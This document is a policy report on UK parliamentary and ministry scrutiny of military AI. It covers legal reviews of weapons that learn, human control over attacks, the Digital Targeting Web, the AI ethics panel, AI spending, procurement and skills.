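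International law also requires a legal check on every new weapon, under Article 36 of a protocol to the Geneva Conventions. This Article 36 review is awkward for a weapon that keeps learning. Yusef said that after enough updates, it is no longer the weapon the lawyers reviewed. The committee therefore wanted thresholds that would trigger a new review (item 22).

Lincoln told the committee that a weapon would have to go back through the process if machine learning substantially changed what it did. Copinger-Symes said that the MOD was considering checks in the field but was "probably not there yet". When Browne asked whether a "black box", a system that even its builders do not understand, could pass a review, Lincoln did not answer yes or no, but said it would have to behave reliably and repeatably. The government later wrote that a new review "would be appropriate" after an update that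 materially changes a weapon. It set no threshold for a material change, so someone must judge each update. Van Diggelen's rule against learning in the field would make that judgement easier, because the weapon would change only when developers issued an update.

The committee's last safeguard was training that gives operators the confidence and ability to override a weapon (item 12). The government agreed, adding only that operators do not need an engineer's knowledge. It was exploring a separate trade for military AI operators, with licences and regular recertification, which Lisvane welcomed. Training should help with automation bias, but it cannot give an operator more time when a weapon acts in under a second.

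### The moment of attack

Most of these safeguards apply before anyone uses the weapon, and the government relies on them heavily. It wrote that the UK would exercise "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement". It used "involvement" to mean qualified people using their judgement to influence, direct or limit a system at many points in its life, including its design, rules and settings. How much of this happens during an attack depends on the circumstances, and Black had made the same sensible point to the committee. But Yusef shared her campaign's objection that the phrase is vague, and added that it does not specify how anyone would verify the involvement.

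At the September session, Cartlidge gave the committee the closest thing it had to a ministry definition of "fully autonomous". He said Phalanx was not fully autonomous because a commanding officer must judge that a threat justifies switching it on. The system would be fully autonomous if it "could just choose to come on and engage". Almost no weapon would qualify by that standard, since somebody nearly always switches it on.

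Lord Fairfax asked whether a person's order to release a swarm of defensive drones would be enough human involvement if the drones then decided for themselves how to fight an incoming swarm. Cartlidge said the case was hypothetical, but that tight settings would arguably make it acceptable. Fairfax repeated that the drones would be fully autonomous once released, and Lincoln again pointed to their design and settings over the whole life cycle. Neither Cartlidge nor Lincoln said that a person would have to approve an attack.

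Although the committee and the ministry use the same words, they disagree. Neither requires a person to approve every shot, but the committee gave special weight to human control over selecting and attacking targets, whereas the ministry is willing to rely more on earlier human choices.

Attlee's two examples, the parked armoured battalion that has given up and the drone cut off by jamming, show why this matters. In the first, Attlee assumed that an officer makes the final decision, which he took to be current policy. If the officer has instead only told the drone to attack armoured vehicles in that area, the drone may still attack the battalion, even after plenty of human involvement in preparing good data, completing the legal review and fully training the operator. The ministry could reply that this context calls for an officer to make the final decision, but its wording allows that without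 requiring it.

In the second example, the jammed drone would be useless if a person had to approve each attack. Prior control is a reasonable compromise here if the officer limits the drone to a small area, a short time and moving vehicles, and sets it to turn back otherwise. The case for prior control would be much weaker in a village. Even on open ground, a jammed drone might come across the surrendering battalion from the first example, and nobody could call it off.

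Clement-Jones remarked that Attlee had in a sense argued against himself. But the two examples are consistent, since the first shows what an army loses by removing the officer and the second shows why it might do so anyway. Minto told the House that the key safeguard was human involvement throughout a system's life cycle, in a form that depended on the system and its surroundings. When Baroness Anderson asked what new processes would keep people accountable for fully autonomous weapons, he promised to publish rules that year on governance, accountability and reporting.

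### The rulebook on dependable AI

The committee had asked the government to explain how it would put its five ethical principles into practice (item 26) and set standards for every stage of a weapon's life (item 27). The government fully agreed and promised a rulebook, "Dependable AI in Defence", in early 2024. Lincoln had told the committee that the rulebook would require developers to analyse the hazards of using AI, including data failures, and that the MOD would then verify their work.

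The published version, Joint Service Publication 936, came out in November 2024, after Labour took power. According to AGORA's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence (UK MoD)* (2024), a summary in an online archive of AI policies, the MOD must follow national and international law whenever it develops or uses AI. It must also follow the five principles of human centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. The rulebook also includes guidance on ethics governance, quality, safety, security and assurance, so it covers much of what the committee wanted.

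It is less clear about the moment of attack. The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional development, gives the British standard in the rulebook as "appropriate human oversight". The American standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Both leave "appropriate" open, but the American wording specifies what people must judge. A person can oversee a system without deciding on any particular attack, much like Calder's person "on the loop".

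The policy behind the rulebook may also change. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Minutes of 11th EAP meeting* (2025), an official told the ministry's ethics panel in December 2025 that the MOD needed to refresh its approach to AI. The official cited rapid technological change since 2022 and the threats and opportunities in the government's 2025 Strategic Defence Review.

### The Digital Targeting Web

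That review also backed the Digital Targeting Web, a plan to connect "sensors" that find targets, "deciders" who choose what to do and "effectors" that strike. Noah Sylvia describes the plan in *The UK's Digital Targeting Web*, a paper of 3 November 2026 from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London. The review pledged more than £1 billion, and the government promised a first working version in 2026 and delivery in 2027. By 2030 the armed forces should be able to find, decide on and strike targets "at a pace that overwhelms adversaries".

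RUSI's *Making Sense of Britain's Digital Targeting Web* describes the web as a broad framework for joining up many systems. This makes it a difficult case for the committee's approach. Much of it will be software that never fires anything but whose suggestions may determine what people fire at. Van Diggelen had warned the committee that decision-support AI could lead to the use of weapons in a less visible way, and that people could lose control of it too.

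The Army's part of the web is Asgard, which links sensors to weapons and is meant to make the Army "ten times more lethal", according to Drone Wars UK's *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes*. In January 2026 the MOD named 26 companies that would work on Asgard under a four-year contract. The ministry described their products as "decision-supporting". Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems* called them autonomous targeting systems and quoted critics who expected faster targeting to kill more civilians. The same software could fit either description, depending on how much time and information the people making the decisions have.

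Official accounts of the Digital Targeting Web include people. POST, Parliament's science and technology research office, describes a hypothetical attack in which enemy drones approach a British base on an island. A warship destroys some of them, and data on the rest passes automatically to a headquarters, where human decision-makers confirm the threat. The Ministry of Defence's *Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026* (2026) promises more automation and machine learning, and says that sharing information widely will let British forces act faster than their adversaries.

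In November 2026 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reportedly found the phrase "autonomous by default, human by exception" in slides about the web. If the phrase refers to moving and sorting data, it fits POST's example and should worry few people. If it refers to choosing and attacking targets, it reverses the priority the committee asked for and is hard to reconcile with Minto's assurance that people would always be involved. Even "context-appropriate" involvement suggests that somebody considers the context first, whereas a default applies until somebody intervenes.

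RUSI's paper is mainly about making the web work. None of its eight key recommendations deals directly with human control, though several affect it. RUSI wants the MOD to fix shortages of digital skills among the people who design, check and operate the web, and to balance checks on software with the need for speed. Another RUSI publication, *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, warns that forces may give up human consideration for speed as these tools become normal. Queen Mary University of London's *Britain’s plan for defence AI risks the ethical and legal integrity* argues that controlling AI is more complicated than controlling a fleet of tanks because AI becomes part of how people think.

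RUSI also recommends large, realistic exercises to test whether the web shares data properly and improves results on the battlefield. These exercises could also measure how long decision-makers spend on each target and how often they reject the software's bad suggestions. Those measurements would be better evidence of human control than a diagram showing where a person fits in the process.

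## Scrutiny, spending and the ministry's ability to buy AI

Even if the MOD measured how long its people spend on each target, someone outside the ministry would have to see the results. The committee's remaining recommendations concern outside scrutiny of this kind and whether the ministry employs people who can judge the AI it buys.

### Parliament and the public

The committee wanted ministers to win "democratic endorsement" for AI in weapons. According to UK Parliament's *Government warned to proceed with caution in development and use of AI*, this meant helping the public understand autonomous weapons, giving Parliament a larger role in decisions about them, and keeping public confidence as they come into use. The committee asked the government to give Parliament and its select committees enough time and information to examine its policy (item 34). It accepted that some of the information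 is sensitive, but said there are established ways to handle it and secrecy must not be used to "sidestep accountability". It also asked the government to engage with the public (item 35).

The UK Government called accountability to Parliament "of paramount importance" and pointed to the evidence and closed briefings it had given the committee. It promised to share suitable information about classified programmes through unspecified "appropriate mechanisms". It said defence does not usually consult or poll "the public at large". Instead, it relied on its ethics panel, events such as an annual AI summit, contacts with academics and campaigners, and research by others, including a government survey of attitudes to data and AI.

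Most of those channels reach people who already follow the subject, and a general survey about data is a poor guide to whether voters would let a drone choose its target. The ministry had also set itself a higher standard by writing in the ethics panel's terms of reference that it must "reflect the values of our citizens" (Ministry of Defence, 2020), and that standard is hard to meet without asking citizens for their views.

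In the April 2024 debate, the Conservative peer Lord Holmes of Richmond cited in vitro fertilisation as a model for public engagement. He said it once sounded like science fiction, and the public came to accept it because a commission under Lady Warnock engaged people on the issue. The comparison has limits, since a ministry cannot publish exactly how a weapon recognises its targets without helping an enemy to fool it. But the ministry could consult the public on general rules, such as when an officer must approve an attack.

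Lisvane complained that the government had accepted the recommendation on Parliament but had seemingly made no effort to show how accountability would work. He wanted Parliament to anticipate problems rather than react to them, which depends on what ministers disclose. The Earl of Erroll doubted that Parliament could keep up, saying, "We are no good at scrutinising at high speed." He agreed that some scrutiny was necessary but warned against slowing everything down.

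Erroll is probably right about individual systems, which can change several times during one inquiry, but the rules governing them change more slowly. Parliament could usefully examine the rules on when a weapon needs a new legal review, or on the minimum human involvement in an attack, without inspecting every software update, though ministers would first have to set those rules.

### The AI Ethics Advisory Panel

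The ministry's main source of outside challenge is its AI Ethics Advisory Panel, which first met in March 2021. The Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2021) record that officials told members at that meeting to give "honest and open advice and scrutiny" on policy documents and to raise issues the ministry should consider. The panel helped develop the five ethical principles and advised on the Defence AI Strategy.

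In January 2024 the members of the ministry's AI Ethics Advisory Panel included Nick Colosimo of the arms company BAE Systems, Peter Lee, a professor of applied ethics at Portsmouth, and Merel Ekelhof, a former UN researcher on autonomy who was working at the US Department of Defense (Ministry of Defence, 2024). Three of the Lords committee's witnesses, Taddeo, Ramchurn and Moyes, were also members. Moyes coordinates the campaign for a treaty that the ministry opposes. He, Ramchurn and two other outside experts did not attend the panel's seventh meeting, held that month, according to the *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (Ministry of Defence, 2024).

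The ministry's second most senior official chairs the panel, although ministers have called it independent. Paul Lincoln held that post in 2023 and 2024, and he had also defended the ministry's policy before the Lords committee. The ministry describes the panel as advisory, with no power to make decisions and no formal place in the ministry's governance.

Drone Wars UK's *MoD’s AI ethics panel expert tells Lord’s Committee* (2023) reported that Taddeo told the committee more should be done. The group's *Military AI* (2023) blamed the ministry for being slow to produce ethical tools while developing AI systems at full speed, and did not blame the members, who seemed keen.

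The committee said it had not yet found the transparency and challenge that the government claimed were central to its approach (item 32). It asked for the panel's terms of reference, membership, agendas and minutes, and for an annual transparency report. It also wanted the panel to cover AWS explicitly and to review how the ethical principles work in armed conflict (item 33).

The government accepted that it had "more to do". By the debate in April 2024 it had published the panel's membership and terms of reference, and the minutes of its first six meetings. It said it was looking at options for regular reporting but did not promise an annual report. It also replied that the panel's terms already covered AWS and armed conflict. Even if they do, members can review only what officials bring them. The government's best example was a meeting in September 2023, when the panel considered a report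 on how three research projects had applied the principles, but research projects are very different from a weapon in combat. The government was still considering whether independent experts could examine sensitive military cases.

Publication has made it easier to see how seldom the panel meets. The plan in 2021 was for quarterly meetings, which would have meant about 20 by the end of 2025, but the panel had held only 11. The Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025) records a meeting on 19 February, and the eleventh meeting came ten months later, in December. It is unclear whether the panel has met since. The ministry's page says that the panel meets "several times a year" and is central to putting the principles into practice.

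### What the ministry spends on AI

The committee also wanted Parliament to be able to track spending on military AI. It found that without statistics nobody could judge whether the UK was spending an appropriate amount or compare its spending with that of other countries (item 1), so it asked the MOD to publish an annual figure in its regular series of financial statistics (item 2).

The government supported transparency in principle but said an authoritative total for AI spending would be extremely hard to produce. AI is usually a component of something larger, and the ministry's accounts record the cost of the whole programme. The government compared the task to working out the value of the AI in a smartphone. Lord Stevens agreed, telling the Lords that AI would become so widespread and embedded that its cost would be "financially impossible to demarcate".

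Minto then told the House that the MOD had about 250 AI projects under way or about to start. It had spent more than £54 million on AI-specific research in the last financial year, triple the earlier level, and £115 million over three years. Beyond raw research, he said, the investment was probably nearer to £400 million.

He did not say what period the £400 million covered. If it covered one year, it was more than seven times the research figure for that year; if three, it was about three and a half times the research total. The uncertainty supports the government's point that the boundary is hard to draw, but it also supports the committee's request, because the MOD would have to state the period and what it counted if it published a series. Each year, the MOD could publish its spending on AI research and on contracts mainly for AI, leaving out software built into a frigate. The total would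 be incomplete but would show a trend.

Without official totals, others have had to estimate. The House of Commons Defence Committee's *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK defence* (2025) cites an academic, Simona Soare, who noted estimates that the UK invests twice as much in defence AI as France and Germany. It also cites two consultancies that valued the UK's military AI sector at about £285 million in 2023. That is smaller than Minto's £400 million, although the two figures measure different things.

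In 2024 the government said it was exploring "medium-term solutions" and planned to make AI a separate category in its purchasing records, which could eventually produce better figures. It is unclear whether the MOD has since begun the annual series the committee requested.

### Buying AI

The committee heard widespread concern about how the MOD buys equipment (item 28). Lisvane told the Lords that witnesses had described a lack of accountability, too much bureaucracy and little capability in software and data. Hamilton said the ministry had been poor at procurement for years, including when he was responsible for some of it.

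AI makes these old faults more serious. The ministry can spend years specifying an armoured vehicle and then use it for decades, but an AI model may be out of date before anyone signs the contract, and each update can change how it behaves. The committee therefore proposed an independent committee of experienced executives to overhaul the procurement system (item 29). They would advise on how to set clear objectives for an AI system before buying it, and how to monitor and enforce them once it was in use, including through regular independent audits. Suppliers would have to support their products for as long as they were in service. Lisvane called for a "complete reset" in an interview published by Naval Technology.

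The government agreed that it needed significant change. It was moving away from "waterfall" programmes, in which a buyer settles the whole specification at the start and the work then proceeds in stages. A unit called Commercial X would buy digital technology faster, often from small companies. In response to the proposal for an independent committee, ministers promised only to "examine options" for adding outside expertise, "potentially including an independent body". Lisvane counted this as acceptance of a recommendation to explore the idea, but his committee had asked the government to set up the body. In its answer on procurement, the government did not take up the proposals for regular independent audits or through-life support.

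The reforms dealt mainly with speed, whereas the committee also wanted control after purchase. Stevens wanted Parliament to help with speed by accepting more risk in trials and giving officials freedom to try new kinds of contract, without "post-hoc 'Gotcha' censure". That would suit experiments, where failure does little damage, but it is less persuasive for software that helps to choose targets.

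Lord Mitchell was the harshest critic of the government's reply, which he called "tepid and, on occasion, wrong". He thought the MOD was comfortable with traditional arms companies such as BAE Systems and Lockheed Martin but temperamentally unsuited to Silicon Valley. To show how fast the market moves, he pointed out that his own committee's report had mentioned the chip designer Nvidia in a single footnote, and by the time of the debate Nvidia was the third most valuable company on the US stock market. The committee had missed Anduril, an American maker of AI weapons, altogether.

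In the same debate, Labour promised to create a national armaments director responsible for procurement, and it did so after taking office. A witness who had worked on the 2025 Strategic Defence Review later told a parliamentary committee that it used to take six years to get from an idea to a contract. The review set targets of two years for major platforms, one year for upgrades and three months for commercial technology.

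In one example of faster buying, the MOD issued the tender for the Army's Asgard contracts in July 2025 and named the suppliers six months later. Drone Wars UK's *Killing By Code* describes the arrangement, an "Open Framework", as ongoing development work rather than the purchase of a finished product. This suits software and lets the Army replace a supplier that performs poorly. But because the product keeps changing, it is harder to fix objectives in advance, as the committee wanted, so regular audits matter more.

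The long-delayed Defence Investment Plan followed in summer 2026. According to Drone Wars UK, it describes a new Uncrewed Systems Centre in Swindon as the MOD's "centre of excellence" for drones and their digital use, where the ministry will develop and test drones with industry. Running its own trials would make the ministry less dependent on suppliers' claims, but a centre that develops drones with their makers is not the independent auditor the committee had in mind. John Healey resigned as Defence Secretary that summer. Dan Jarvis succeeded him, and Wes Streeting soon replaced Jarvis.

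### Pay and skills

To buy AI better, the MOD needs staff who can question suppliers' claims. The committee found that civil service pay grades limited the ministry's salaries for AI specialists to around 50 percent of what companies offered, and that ethical concerns also put some people off (item 30). It wrote, "This situation cannot be allowed to continue." It suggested new pay scales or seconding staff from industry (item 31).

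The government conceded that it might not be able to match private pay. To attract recruits, it offered interesting problems and a sense of purpose, and said it was exploring more flexible recruitment and retention allowances. It also promised to appoint someone to lead on AI talent and to encourage exchanges with industry and universities. Minto added that new recruits would be able to "zigzag" between the regular forces, the reserves and private companies. The government did not respond to the point about ethical concerns.

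Mitchell observed that the best AI programmers could earn six- or seven-figure sums, and expected the pay gap to grow. He was not sure that ministers had heard the suggestion about secondments. That was a little unfair, since they had promised more exchanges, though without saying how many people would move or when. Neither side discussed the risk that an engineer on loan from a supplier could end up assessing that supplier's bid, or a rival's.

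In January 2025 the Commons Defence Committee found many of the same faults as the Lords had 13 months earlier, including a gap between the ministry's rhetoric and reality. It wanted AI to form a larger part of military education and specialists to be able to move more easily between civilian and defence work. Smaller companies reported complex procurement and trouble getting security clearance for their staff. Edward Stringer, a retired air marshal, described "very good people working very hard" in a slightly fragmented system. In November 2026 RUSI still listed the shortage of digital skills as a problem.

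### Whether Parliament has returned to the subject

Mitchell had pushed for a formal mechanism to keep the Lords report up to date, and told the House that the government had "totally ignored this request". The committee did not request one in any of its 36 numbered items, which made it easier to ignore. In the debate, Mitchell asked Minto to suggest a structure for continuous review, but Minto did not offer one. Lisvane closed by predicting that the Lords would need to consider the subject again soon.

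Neither House appears to have held another full inquiry into autonomous weapons since. The Commons inquiry came closest. Its specialist adviser, Kenneth Payne, had given evidence to the Lords, and MPs questioned Cartlidge, Lincoln and Copinger-Symes, as the Lords had. But MPs chose not to take evidence on the safety and accountability of lethal AI because the Lords had already covered it. This avoided duplication, but the Lords committee had dissolved, and the permanent Commons committee that could have pursued those questions concentrated on how to adopt AI faster. The government replied to the MPs in April 2025, as BATTLESPACE Updates' *Parliamentary Questions* (2025) noted.

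Since then Parliament has looked at the subject in shorter sessions. APPG AI's *AI in Military and Defence* (2026) records a two-hour meeting on AI-enabled weapons in September 2025, but an all-party group is informal and has none of a select committee's powers. In February 2026 the House of Commons Defence Committee held a single session on future warfare, drawing on lessons from Ukraine (*One-off Session on the Future of Warfare*, 2026).

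Members can also put written questions to ministers. One asked in March 2026 whether the armed forces could legally require AI companies under contract to carry out fully autonomous lethal operations or mass surveillance. Pollard (2026), in *Armed Forces*, replied for the ministry six weeks later that its procurement and assurance processes were "rigorous" and that it dealt with industry only within agreed contracts. A select committee could have asked a follow-up question on the spot.

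Campaigners and journalists have done some of this work instead. *Britain's military AI revolution* (Overton, 2026) argued in October that secrecy, reliance on private contractors and weak safeguards raised concerns about human control. A month later, *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* (Thomas, 2026) reported, based on a freedom of information request, that the ministry keeps no central record of such use and leaves individual staff to verify what AI tools produce. Office software is far less dangerous than a weapon, but the lack of records also matters for scrutiny, because an MP who reads an MOD policy paper may be unable to find out whether AI helped to write it.
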